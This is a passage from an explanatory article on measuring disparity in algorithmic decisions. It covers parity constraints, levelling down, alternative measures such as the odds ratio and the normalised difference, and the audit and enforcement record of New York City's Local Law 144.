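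Yeom and Tschantz connect each assumption to a fairness criterion. They say a model amplifies disparity if its selection gap is larger than the true gap between the groups. If the groups are truly equal, any selection gap is amplification, so statistical parity is the appropriate test. If the records are accurate, equalised odds is enough to prevent amplification, because TPR − FPR can't exceed one. Equalised odds also allows a perfect model, which statistical parity forbids when base rates differ.

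If the 20-point gap for the ordinary course is real, a model with equal selection rates can be at most 90% accurate, averaged over the two groups. If the gap comes from biased records instead, a model with equalised odds will reproduce part of it. Yeom and Tschantz doubt that either extreme holds in practice, so they also consider cases in which only part of the recorded gap is real. In the worked example, the selection gap is 14 points and the recorded gap is 20, so the model avoids amplifying the disparity only if at least 70% of the recorded gap is real.

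Some cases are fairly clear. *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (2021) points out that 99% of breast cancer occurs in women, so a diagnostic model should predict it far more often for women. It contrasts this with a college entrance exam on which ethnic groups perform differently because they had unequal opportunities. A college that wants to correct that injustice could reasonably treat the groups' base rates as equal. Rearrest is more ambiguous. Yeom and Tschantz cite evidence that police arrest Black Americans more often than white Americans for the same crime, so a difference in rearrest rates may overstate any difference in reoffending.

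A gap in loan repayment can have more than one explanation, although repayment looks more objective and Bargh and colleagues treat it that way. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, discuss an example from Reuben Binns in which women have repaid less often than men. Lenders may have given men more time to pay, so that equally reliable men and women ended up with different records. Or women may have been single parents more often and found it harder to repay. In the second case the records are accurate, but someone could still object that the circumstances behind them are unjust. Binns argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) that the important disagreement is over such assumptions, not over which formula to use.

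Hertweck and colleagues argue that statistical parity is not always right, even when injustice caused the difference in base rates. They imagine that discrimination has left one group living near polluting factories, so its babies are more likely to be born with a severe disorder. A treatment during pregnancy prevents the disorder but causes recurrent migraines, and a perfect test identifies who needs it. This group receives the treatment more often because of an injustice, but equalising the treatment rates would mean either denying it to someone who needs it or giving it to someone who doesn't.

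They also argue that parity can matter even without past injustice. After a flood, a system that sends rescue drones where they will save the most lives would favour a dense city over its suburbs. If one group mostly lives in the suburbs, its members have a much lower chance of rescue, even if they chose freely where to live. Hertweck and colleagues think fairness requires moving towards equal chances, though they accept the need to balance this against the number of lives saved.

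The disease example refutes a universal rule, but it is a poor guide to hiring because jobs are scarce and most applicants want one. Hertweck and colleagues reply that other decisions also bring mixed benefits, since admission to a university that is too demanding can harm a student. Even so, a rejected applicant who would have done the job well has a reason to complain that a healthy patient spared unnecessary treatment does not have.

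### A hiring experiment with known bias

In most hiring data, nobody knows what the base rates would be without discrimination. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an audit study, in which researchers send employers fictitious applications that are comparable except for one characteristic. In that study, Neumark, Burn and Button sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities to test for age discrimination. Employers called back 19% of applicants aged about 30 and 14% of those aged about 50 or 65, a ratio of 0.75. Since the résumés were comparable, the ratio should have been close to one.

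Sariola and colleagues tested a common remedy for such a gap:

1. They deleted older applicants without a callback from the training data, at random, until both age groups had the same callback rate.
2. They trained two kinds of model on the remaining data to predict callbacks. One was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and the other was a neural network.
3. Each model selected the 16% of test applicants with the highest predicted chance of a callback, matching the overall rate in the data.
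4. They compared the models' false positive rates by age, first using the employers' actual decisions as the correct answers and then using repaired ones.

To correct the answers, they estimated how much age had affected each applicant's chance of a callback. They then moved callbacks from younger applicants to older ones until the two groups had equal callback rates.

Before the remedy, the random forest's false positive rate was 3.8 percentage points higher for younger applicants. Afterwards it was 3.1 points lower, so the remedy seemed to have overcorrected the bias against older applicants. With the repaired answers, however, the rate was higher for younger applicants by 4.2 points for the random forest and 9.5 points for the neural network. The paper's abstract gives the neural network's gap as a disparity of about 10%. Repairing the training data as well reduced the random forest's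 gap from 4.2 points to 1.7, but slightly lowered predictive performance.

The 10% figure is a difference in false positive rates, not in selection rates. Repairing the test answers does not change whom a model selects, so it can't change the model's disparity ratio. After the repair, both age groups have a callback rate of about 16%. The selection-rate formula shows that a false positive gap of 9.5 points raises the younger group's selection rate by about 8 points, unless the model also selects a smaller share of the younger applicants who deserve a callback. The 10% figure therefore shows that the model makes different errors for the two groups, but not necessarily that it selects younger people more often.

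The exact size of the gap is also uncertain. The audit design justifies making the callback rates equal, but it doesn't show which individual decisions were wrong. The aim was to correct decisions in which age was decisive, yet the published algorithm gives callbacks to the older applicants who were estimated to benefit least from being younger. The models also predicted callbacks poorly. When comparing an applicant who got a callback with one who didn't, they ranked the first higher only about 58% or 59% of the time, while guessing would achieve 50%. The finding that biased answers can reverse the apparent direction of a disparity is better supported than the 10% figure.

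That reversal was larger when Sariola and colleagues made the data more like ordinary hiring records, in which age is correlated with other characteristics. Applicants who listed Spanish got more callbacks, and the original experiment had spread this skill evenly across ages. The researchers removed résumés until 90% of younger applicants and 10% of older ones listed it. The neural network's false positive rate was then 11 points lower for younger applicants when measured against the employers' decisions, but 27 points higher when measured against the repaired answers.

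## Can a model reach a ratio of one without helping the worse-off group?

A model can reach a disparity ratio of one without giving anyone in the unprivileged group a better outcome, because both groups' selection rates can fall to the same level. Developers often equalise the rates by post-processing, which changes how a trained model's scores become decisions without changing the model itself.

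### A separate threshold for each group

Suppose a model estimates each applicant's probability of doing a job well, and an employer accepts everyone above 0.5. Of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, 500 men and 300 women score above 0.5, so the ratio is 0.6. Post-processing gives each group its own threshold. The employer could keep the men's threshold at 0.5 and lower the women's until 500 women pass.

Fairlearn's tool for this, ThresholdOptimizer, works in three steps when the goal is statistical parity:

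1. For each group, it calculates the selection rate and the performance that every possible threshold would give.
2. It finds the common selection rate at which overall performance, weighted by group size, is highest.
3. If no single threshold gives a group exactly that rate, it chooses at random between two thresholds.

The same randomisation can equalise other rates. In one example in the user guide, the tool predicts which hospital patients will be readmitted, with equal true positive rates for women and men. It flags every woman who scores above 0.110 and flags those between 0.096 and 0.110 with 37% probability, so two women with the same score in that range can get different predictions.

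The tool has to use each person's group when it makes a decision. The guide warns that separate rules might count as disparate treatment (treating people differently because of their group) under US law. Raghavan and Kim report that this worry has limited the use of such techniques in employment.

### Many routes to the same ratio

The employer can reach a ratio of one in several ways:

| Change | Women accepted | Men accepted | Ratio |
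|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 500 | 0.6 |
| Accept more women | 500 | 500 | 1 |
| Accept fewer men | 300 | 300 | 1 |
| Accept more women and fewer men | 400 | 400 | 1 |
| Accept fewer of both | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Accept more of both | 800 | 800 | 1 |

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, point out that parity requires the two groups to have the same rate but doesn't set that rate, so another goal has to. That goal is usually accuracy, which favours changing decisions about people whose predicted chance of success is closest to 50%. Rejecting a woman with a 48% chance of success is wrong 48% of the time and accepting her is wrong 52% of the time, so accepting her adds only 0.04 expected mistakes. Accepting a woman with a 32% chance adds 0.36.

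Suppose each group has 100 people in every tenth of the probability scale between 0.3 and 0.7. Accepting 200 more women means lowering their threshold from 0.5 to 0.3, which adds about 40 mistakes. Accepting 100 more women and 100 fewer men means moving the threshold to 0.4 for women and 0.6 for men, which adds only about 20. A tool that maximises accuracy will therefore reject those 100 men, although the employer could have reached parity without rejecting them. When Mittelstadt and his co-authors ran standard examples from Fairlearn and AIF360, both toolkits raised the disadvantaged group's rate and lowered the advantaged group's.

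Accuracy doesn't always show, however, whether a model reached parity by helping the worse-off group. In *When mitigating bias is unfair*, Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023) trained models with several bias-reduction methods and tuned them, where possible, to similar accuracy and parity scores. On the Adult census data, one method gave about 9% of people the favourable prediction and another about 17%. The method with the lower rate had reached parity by accepting fewer men. The methods also affected different people. In each of the study's five datasets, fewer than 9% of the people whose prediction was changed by at least one method had it changed by all of them.

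### Three ratios that moved towards one

Narla tested ThresholdOptimizer in eight evaluations using seven independent data sources. Three of the evaluations report a ratio for a fixed pair of groups before and after the tool was set to equalise selection rates. The table gives the results for gradient-boosting models, which combine many small decision trees.

| Evaluation and prediction | Groups compared | Ratio | Widest gap between any two groups | Predicted rates |
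|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law School, passing the bar | Minority / majority | 0.643 to 0.957 | 35.1 to 3.0 points | 63% and 98% to 67% and 70% |
| Lending Club, default | Lowest / highest income quartile | 2.778 to 0.973 | 2.4 to 1.8 points | Under 4% to about 40% |
| Agricultural loans, default | Partnerships / corporations | 0.653 to 1.042 | 0.9 to 3.1 points | About 2% to 16–19% |

The ratio for Lending Club, an online lender, is an adverse ratio because default is the unfavourable outcome. Borrowers in the lowest income quartile had defaulted 1.44 times as often as those in the highest, so the original model greatly exaggerated the disparity. The constrained model removed the disparity by predicting default for about 40% of borrowers in every quartile, twice the 20% who defaulted in the data. If a lender refused everyone the model flagged, it would refuse about 400 of every 1,000 low-income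 borrowers under the constrained model, compared with fewer than 40 under the original.

The ratio of 2.778 also made the original gap in approvals look larger than it was. The original model predicted repayment for at least 96% of every quartile, so the disparity ratio for the favourable outcome was at least 0.96.

For agricultural loans, the ratio moved slightly past one while the rate difference tripled. The ratio compares partnerships with corporations, whose rates were less than one percentage point apart both before and after, while the difference is between the business types that the model flagged most and least often. Every type ended up with a predicted default rate of at least 16%, although only 5% of the loans in the data defaulted.

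Minority students did gain in Law School, which looks like the clearest success, but most of the improvement in the ratio came from predicting that fewer majority students would pass. Per 1,000 students in each group, the model predicted that roughly 35 more minority students and roughly 280 fewer majority students would pass. The rates behind these figures follow from the ratio R and the difference D, since p = D / (1 − R).

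Across all the evaluations, the parity constraint narrowed the widest gap in 9 of the 14 cases where that gap began above 20 points, and widened it in 3 of the 4 where it began below 5. Tiny groups explain four of the five failures among the large gaps. The COMPAS test data, for example, included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. The fifth failure disappeared when Narla chose the thresholds on data that the model had not trained on. The constraint is fairly reliable at narrowing a large gap, but a narrower gap can come with much worse rates for everyone.

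### Did the constraint cause the change?

Narla cautions that the comparison changed the threshold as well as adding the constraint. The original models used the standard threshold of 0.5, while the constrained ones used thresholds chosen to maximise balanced accuracy. For loans, balanced accuracy is the average of the share of defaulters the model flags and the share of repayers it clears, so each defaulter counts for more than each repayer when defaults are rare.

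This change of objective can shift the rates substantially even without a parity constraint. Let b be the overall default rate and q one borrower's probability of default. Flagging that borrower raises the expected share of defaulters who are flagged in proportion to q / b, and lowers the expected share of non-defaulters who are left unflagged in proportion to (1 − q) / (1 − b). The gain is larger than the loss whenever q is greater than b. A model that maximises balanced accuracy will therefore flag anyone whose risk is above average, so the threshold falls from 50% to 20% for Lending Club and 5% for agricultural loans. Most students pass the bar exam, so the threshold for predicting a pass rises. The predicted rates in all three evaluations moved in the expected direction, except for the small rise for minority law students.

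Narla did not test a model that maximised balanced accuracy without a parity constraint, so we cannot separate the effect of the constraint from that of the new objective. Suppose such a model flagged 50% of Lending Club's lowest income quartile and 30% of its highest. The new objective would then have raised the rate for low-income borrowers from under 4% to 50%, and the constraint would have helped them by cutting it to 40%. The study shows that a ratio can approach one while every group's outcomes get worse, but not that the constraint made them worse. Fairlearn's tool maximises plain accuracy by default, so users who keep that setting may not see such large shifts.

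### The argument against levelling down

Philosophers use the term "levelling down" for reducing inequality by making the better-off worse off. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to it in machine learning when it doesn't benefit the worse-off group. They imagine a cancer-screening model that misses more cancers among Black patients than among white patients. The developers first lower the threshold for Black patients, which catches more of their cancers but also causes more false alarms. If a gap remains, the developers can close it by raising the threshold for white patients. More white patients then have undiagnosed cancer, and no Black patient is better off.

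They also argue that levelling down can insult the people it is meant to help. After a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them, showing that it would rather have no pools than shared ones. Black and white residents then had equal access, and the Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971.

The objection is weaker when the supply of a benefit is fixed. If an employer has 800 jobs for the 2,000 applicants in the example, it can hire 100 more women only by hiring 100 fewer men. Mittelstadt and his co-authors accept that a privileged group may have to lose something in such cases, and give the example of college athletics budgets that have long favoured men's teams. Cancer diagnosis is different because finding one patient's cancer doesn't require missing another's.

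Their alternative is to set a minimum rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates. On the Adult data, they raised women's rate of favourable predictions to the men's level without changing the men's. This reduced accuracy more than moving both rates to a value in between, as in the example, where accepting 200 more women adds 40 mistakes instead of 20. Those mistakes can harm the people they seem to favour. A minimum approval rate for loans may lead a bank to lend to people who cannot repay, and a lender could meet any minimum by approving everyone.

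### The ratio as a training target

A developer can instruct a program to find the most accurate model whose ratio is at least 0.8. Raghavan and Kim worry that developers will then build models that pass this test without asking why the disparity arose. Even a model that selects people at random would pass. They write that firms often test a model, remove the data that contribute most to a disparity, and repeat until the model passes. Firms describe this as a good-faith effort to avoid discrimination, but it also protects them from lawsuits.

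A firm can also improve the ratio without changing the model. Suppose a vendor built the employer's model and tests it on the same 1,000 men and 1,000 women, getting a ratio of 0.6. The vendor then adds 250 highly qualified women to the test data, and the model accepts 225 of them. The women's selection rate rises to 525 / 1,250, or 42%, and the ratio rises to 0.84. The model now passes the four-fifths rule, but its decisions about real applicants haven't changed.

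A firm can also reach a ratio close to one by choosing a cut-off at which men and women pass at similar rates, even if men hold most of the top places in the ranking. If recruiters then work down the list from the top, they will interview mostly men. These arguments are about incentives and are not evidence of how many firms behave this way.

### The case for parity constraints

Raghavan and Kim also see advantages in parity tests. Since the disparity ratio doesn't treat a company's past decisions as the correct answers, it can reveal a problem that biased records would hide. A low ratio also puts pressure on the company to justify its criteria or look for better ones. The company may be able to reduce the disparity with little loss of accuracy, because several models can be about equally accurate but produce quite different disparities.

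There is also evidence that parity methods often do raise the unprivileged group's selection rate. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) applied eight bias-reduction methods to 32 prediction tasks on data about income, credit, reoffending, bank marketing and healthcare. Across the 256 cases, the unprivileged group's selection rate rose significantly in 64% and fell in 3%, while the privileged group's rate fell in 52% and rose in 7%. One method, which gives more weight to under-represented people in the training data, raised the unprivileged group's average rate from 34.8% to 38.5% and lowered the privileged group's from 48.9% to 44.6%.

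This differs from earlier studies of image and language models, in which bias reduction often harmed the better-off group, and sometimes every group, without helping the worse-off one. It suggests that levelling down is not the usual result on the kind of data that lenders and employers use. However, the results are predictions on benchmark datasets, not real lending or hiring decisions. The unprivileged group's true positive rate rose in 55% of cases and its false positive rate in 61%, so the extra favourable predictions went both to people recorded as qualified and to people who weren't.

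Chen and colleagues also applied one of the methods to the unprivileged group alone. That group gained about as much as when they applied the method to everyone, and the privileged group kept its original predictions. The overall selection rate rose by 3.3 percentage points, compared with 2.3 when they applied the method to everyone. Yet the gap between the groups' selection rates was significantly larger in 16 of the 32 tasks and smaller in only one. A developer who cared only about parity would therefore often reject this version, even though it took nothing away from the privileged group.

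### Evidence that would separate compliance from opportunity

A developer who compared each group's selection rate before and after the change would immediately spot a case like Lending Club. Krco and colleagues also recommend counting how many individual decisions changed in each direction, because a group's rate can stay the same while some people lose a favourable outcome and others gain one. To attribute the changes to the constraint, the developer needs a comparison model with the same objective and number of places but no constraint.

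Higher selection rates are good evidence of new opportunity only if the people selected benefit. Suppose a parity constraint leads a bank to approve 200 more low-income borrowers. If they repay about as often as other borrowers who barely qualified, the old model probably overlooked good customers. If most of them default, the bank has improved its ratio by giving people debts they cannot manage.

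ThresholdOptimizer's random choices could provide a more direct test. When people with nearly the same score are accepted or rejected by lottery, researchers could compare the later earnings or debts of the two groups. They would need many applicants, because the lottery applies only to a narrow band of scores.

If a vendor has gamed the ratio by padding its test data or choosing a convenient cut-off, the ratio among real applicants at the final hiring stage will tend to be lower than the one the vendor reported.

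## Which figures should stand beside the ratio?

A disparity ratio should appear with at least the two groups' rates, and preferably the counts they are based on. A reader can calculate every common measure of disparity from the size of each group and the number of its members who succeeded.

### Six measures of three disparities

The scholarship, shortlist and bank account from the opening examples all have a ratio of 0.5. Most other measures separate them.

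| Measure | What it compares | Scholarship (1% and 2%) | Shortlist (30% and 60%) | Bank account (45% and 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disparity ratio | Chances of success, by division | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rate difference | Chances of success, by subtraction | 1 point | 30 points | 45 points |
| Adverse ratio | Chances of missing out, by division | 1.01 | 1.75 | 5.5 |
| Odds ratio | Odds of success, by division | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
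| Distance between distributions | Average scores, in standard deviations | 0.27 | 0.78 | 1.41 |
| Normalised difference, for groups of equal size | The actual gap with the largest possible gap | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.69 |

The rate difference is the figure to use for counting people. It requires no assumption about how the disparity arose, but it is always small when the outcome is rare.

The odds ratio equals the disparity ratio divided by the adverse ratio. When an outcome is rare, nearly everybody misses out, so the adverse ratio is close to one and the odds ratio is almost the same as the disparity ratio. For the scholarship, the odds ratio is 0.49, which adds nothing to the disparity ratio of 0.5. When nearly everybody succeeds, the disparity ratio is close to one, so the odds ratio is roughly one divided by the adverse ratio. Between these extremes, the odds ratio is easy to misread. Unprivileged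 applicants for the bank account have half the privileged group's chance of getting one, but a reader could take the odds ratio of 0.09 to mean that they have only 9% of that chance.

The distance between distributions is the measure that Scanlan prefers, under the name "estimated effect size". It assumes the cut-off model, with two equally wide bell curves and one pass mark:

Distance = Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(u)

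Here Φ⁻¹ converts a pass rate into the position of the pass mark. If 60% of men pass, the mark is 0.25 standard deviations below the men's average. If 30% of women pass, the mark is 0.52 standard deviations above the women's average. The two averages are therefore 0.78 standard deviations apart, using the unrounded distances.

The measure works as Scanlan intends on his poverty data. As the income line falls from 125% to 75% of the poverty level, the rate difference between Black and white Americans falls from 16.1 percentage points to 10.6, but the distance barely changes. It is 0.54 at both of those lines and 0.55 at the poverty line.

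The distance ranks Raghavan and Kim's two employers in the opposite order from the four-fifths rule. The selective employer fails the rule, with rates of 1.5% and 2%, but has a distance of 0.12. The lenient employer passes, with rates of 73% and 90%, but has a distance of 0.67. The lenient employer also looks worse by the odds ratio, which is 0.30, compared with 0.75 for the selective employer.

However, the result depends on the assumed curve, especially for rare outcomes. If the scores follow logistic distributions, which have slightly heavier tails than the bell curve, the three distances become 0.39, 0.69 and 1.32. The scholarship's figure rises by about 40%, while the bank account's falls by 6%. Two pass rates are not enough to tell which curve is right.

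There may also be no difference in scores at all. Suppose men and women have identical scores, but a recruiter throws away half of the women's applications at random and applies the same pass mark to the rest. The women's rate will be half the men's at every mark. If 2%, 60% or 90% of men pass, the rates are those in the table. The disparity ratio stays at 0.5, as it should, since the recruiter does the same thing each time, but the distance rises from 0.27 to 1.41.

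The cause of the disparity therefore determines which measure is independent of the base rate. The distance is stable when one group's scores are lower by a fixed amount, and the ratio is stable when one group loses a fixed share of its successes. An analyst who doesn't know the cause has no neutral measure to use, which is a good reason to publish the rates themselves.

### The normalised difference

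Žliobaitė's preferred measure corrects a flaw in the plain difference, which can be small even when outcomes favour the privileged group as much as the totals allow. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 people are unprivileged and that 900 of the 1,000 get the favourable outcome. If all 100 privileged people succeed, the other 800 successes go to unprivileged people. Everyone who misses out is then unprivileged, but the success rates are 100% and 89%, a difference of only 11 points.

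The normalised difference divides the actual difference by the largest one possible with the same group sizes and the same overall rate:

δ = D / D_max

D_max = min[ P(favourable) / P(privileged), P(unfavourable) / P(unprivileged) ]

Each P is a share of the whole population. The first fraction applies when the privileged group could take every favourable outcome, leaving the other group with a rate of zero. The second applies when there are more favourable outcomes than privileged people, so everyone who misses out is unprivileged. In the example, the fractions are 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 and 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.11. The smaller is 0.11, so a difference of 11 percentage points gives a normalised difference of one.

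Žliobaitė still accepts the plain difference when the groups are about the same size and the two outcomes are about equally common, because it is simpler to calculate.

The normalised difference has the same blind spot as the ratio, however. In the table it is 0.33 for both the scholarship and the shortlist, although the shortfalls are 10 and 300 people per 1,000. To see why, let w be the privileged group's share of the population. The overall favourable rate is w × p + (1 − w) × u. If this is no higher than w, the first fraction is the smaller one, and dividing the top and bottom by p gives:

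δ = w(1 − R) / [ w + (1 − w)R ]

The formula uses the ratio and the group sizes but not the rates themselves. With equal groups and a ratio of 0.5, it gives 0.25 / 0.75, or 0.33, however rare the outcome is. The result therefore adds no information for a reader who already has the ratio and the group sizes.

When the overall rate is higher than w, the second fraction takes over, and the same steps give a formula that depends on the adverse ratio:

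δ = (1 − w)(A − 1) / [ w + (1 − w)A ]

The bank account example is in this range because 67.5% of people get an account and only half the population is in the privileged group. Its adverse ratio of 5.5 gives a value of 0.69.

The measure also changes with the relative sizes of the groups. For the scholarship rates of 1% and 2%, it is 0.47 if unprivileged people make up a tenth of the applicants and 0.09 if they make up nine-tenths, although each applicant's chance is the same in both cases. The normalised difference therefore measures how close an allocation is to the most unequal one possible, but not what a person loses by belonging to one group.

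None of these measures adjusts for qualifications or other legitimate reasons for a gap. Žliobaitė advises analysts to divide people into similar segments first, and describes a way to do this with differences. For the six Berkeley departments, the analyst treats the average of the men's and women's admission rates in each department as its fair rate. The analyst multiplies that rate by the gap between the shares of men and women who applied there, then adds the results across departments. The total, 17.8 points, is the difference that the choice of department would explain. The actual difference was 14.2 points, which leaves 3.6 points in favour of women. As with the stratified ratio, the result depends on the assumption that the strata are themselves fair.

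### New York's reporting rule

New York City law includes a reporting requirement for the ratio. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars an employer from using an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and its detailed rule took effect on 5 July 2023, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023).

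For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates each category's selection rate and divides it by the rate of the most selected category. The auditor does this three times: for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Asian women. The published summary must include:

- the date of the audit, and the source of its data with an explanation
- the number of applicants in each category
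- each category's selection rate and impact ratio, which is the city's name for the disparity ratio
- the number of people whose category is unknown
- the date on which the employer began using the tool

An auditor may leave out the ratio for a category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify the omission and still give the category's rate and number of applicants. The rule doesn't require a rate difference or a confidence interval, but readers can calculate both from the figures it does require. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied. The rule describes its calculations as consistent with the federal four-fifths paragraph, but it sets them out in full, so they would remain in the rule if the federal government rescinded the Guidelines.

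The rule includes an invented audit of a résumé-screening tool that selects 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women, a ratio of 0.98. Among the 14 categories combining sex and race or ethnicity, only Native American women have a ratio below 0.8. The tool selected 7 of 17 of them, compared with 215 of 412 white men, which gives a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. If every applicant had the same 47.5% chance of selection, seven or fewer of the 17 would be selected about 39% of the time.

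Those 17 women are under 1% of the data, so an auditor could leave out the only ratio below 0.8. That is statistically defensible, but Lum and colleagues' objection to dropping small groups applies here. Reporting the ratio with its interval would show how uncertain it is without leaving the group out.

### Scores above the median

Many tools score candidates instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor calculates a "scoring rate", the share of a category whose scores are above the median of the whole sample. In the rule's example, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit". The scoring rates are 54.3% for 92 men and 44.7% for 76 women, a ratio of 0.82.

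About half of any sample scores above its median, so this method fixes the overall rate near 50%. That has a real advantage, because it removes most of the effect of base rates when readers compare different tools. If the two groups are equally large and no scores are tied, their scoring rates add up to 100%, and a reader can recover both from the ratio. A ratio of 0.8 then means 44.4% and 55.6%. (Ties can upset this. If 40% of applicants score exactly 3 out of 5 and 30% score higher, the median is 3 and the overall rate is only 30%.)

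The disadvantage is that few employers interview exactly half of their applicants. The culture-fit rates imply a distance of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Applying the cut-off model with that distance and two equal groups gives these results:

| Applicants the employer accepts | Privileged rate | Unprivileged rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 90% | 92.2% | 87.8% | 0.95 |
| Top 50% (the scoring rate) | 55.0% | 45.0% | 0.82 |
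| Top 10% | 12.2% | 7.8% | 0.64 |
| Top 2% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 0.54 |

An employer who interviews the top tenth would publish a ratio of 0.82, but the ratio of its interview rates would be 0.64. The ratio of scoring rates can also show no disparity when interview rates differ widely. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but 16 of the 20 highest scores belong to men. The published ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews the top 20, it interviews 4% of the women and 16% of the men, a ratio of 0.25.

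Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, criticised the city's measures for scoring tools and proposed alternatives meant to account better for cut-offs. They worked at Holistic AI, a company that later conducted many of these audits. It would be simpler to require employers to report the selection rates at the cut-off they use, with the scoring rate beside them so that tools can be compared. An employer that ranks candidates and works down the list has no fixed cut-off, but could report the rates among the people it interviewed.

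### What the published audits contain

The fullest evidence on real audits comes from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025). The researchers spent hundreds of hours searching the websites of employers, vendors and auditors, and by early November 2024 had found 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, rather than by sex alone.

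Each audit contains many ratios, so the 53% does not mean that half the tools are biased. Gerchick and colleagues report that an earlier study, *Null Compliance* (2024), found that 96% of 386 published ratios were above 0.8, which is compatible with the 53%. The city's invented audit has 23 categories, three of which serve as the reference and have a ratio of one. If each of the other 20 had a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, independently of the rest, 56% of audits would contain at least one ratio below 0.8. Some of those low ratios would come from chance in small groups and others from real disparities, and readers need the counts to tell them apart.

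Many audits had gaps that make the published ratios less informative still. Race or sex was missing for some applicants in 83% of them, and in several it was missing for more applicants than it was recorded for. To measure how much this matters, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest rates a category could have if everybody of unknown category belonged to it. With n known applicants, s of them selected, and x people unknown:

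s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

The method then divides both limits by the rate of the most selected category. Applied to the city's hypothetical résumé audit, which leaves out 250 people whose sex or race is unknown, it gives a range of 0.81 to 1.17 for the women's ratio. For the 17 Native American women, the range is 0.05 to 1.84, so the reported 0.79 carries almost no information.

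Under this assumption, 70% of the ratios in the real audits could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the assumption is extreme, because the unknown applicants can't all belong to every category at once. When they instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of categories as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

The source of the data matters as much as its completeness. The rule lets an auditor use invented test data when there is too little real data. About 16% of the reports used test data, and one auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores give every group about the same rate whatever the tool does, so a ratio near one computed from them isn't evidence about the tool.

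Auditors may also pool data from several employers. Suppose one employer selects 225 of 450 men and 225 of 450 women, and another selects 25 of 50 men and 10 of 50 women. The second employer's ratio is 0.4, but the pooled ratio is 0.94, and both employers may publish the pooled ratio. Gerchick and colleagues think the audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all for tools from the vendor HireVue, probably include results from the same underlying analyses. Readers often could not tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it.

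Under the city's definition, no ratio can exceed one, because the category with the highest selection rate is always the denominator. Yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above one, generally because auditors disagreed about which categories could serve as the reference. Reporting both rates lets readers redo the division, so they don't have to guess from the ratio alone which way to correct it.

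### Compliance and enforcement

Most employers have published neither audit reports nor the notices they must give to candidates. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a search of 267 employers that found 14 audit reports and 12 notices. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, according to an industry report.

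A missing audit does not prove a violation. The rule covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer who decides that a recruiter's opinion counts as much as the score can conclude that the law doesn't apply. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation, in which outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one who is ignoring the law.

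Employers also have a reason to hold back bad results. The researchers in the Consumer Reports account suggest that lawyers may consider it safer to break the law than to publish evidence for a discrimination suit. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, although every day of use counts as a separate violation. If employers do withhold their worst audits, the published ratios are closer to one than the ratios for all tools in use, but nobody has measured the difference.

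The New York State Comptroller examined DCWP's first two years of enforcement, from July 2023 to June 2025, and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). State auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations where the city had found one, according to the compliance website RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DCWP had particular difficulty when employers did not disclose their use of AI, the Comptroller's office said in a statement reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). An agency that looks for violations by reading published audits will miss employers who publish none.

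The law is still in force, and enforcement may soon become stricter. The title of DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* indicates that DCWP promised improvements after the state's review. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from 17 November, reports that the agency has a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement, more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division. It advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The alert describes the agency's general direction and does not report a penalty under Local Law 144.

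### A minimum report

The New York rule is close to a good minimum because it requires group sizes and rates as well as ratios. It does not require an interval or, for scoring tools, the outcome that candidates experience. For the employer in the shortlist example, a sufficient report would fit in a small table. The 12 applicants of unknown sex were not in the original example.

| Item | Shortlist example |
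|---|---|
| Outcome | A place on the shortlist, decided by the employer's screening of all applications received in one year |
| Counts | 240 of 400 men and 45 of 150 women, plus 12 applicants of unknown sex |
| Rates | 60% of men and 30% of women |
| Rate difference | 30 points (95% interval 21 to 39) |
| Disparity ratio, women / men | 0.50 (95% interval 0.39 to 0.65) |

The outcome definition comes first because readers cannot interpret the other figures without it. It should state which result is favourable, whether the figures are base rates or selection rates, who is in the data and, for a tool that produces scores, the cut-off. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job or position in 62% of the audits, so readers of those audits could not fully establish the outcome definition.

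The counts come next because they show whether the remaining figures deserve much attention. A reader should check the number of successes in each group as well as the number of applicants, and how many people are missing. Here the 12 unknown applicants matter little, because even if all of them were women, the ratio would be between 0.46 and 0.59. If 200 were missing, the reader could stop here and ask for better data.

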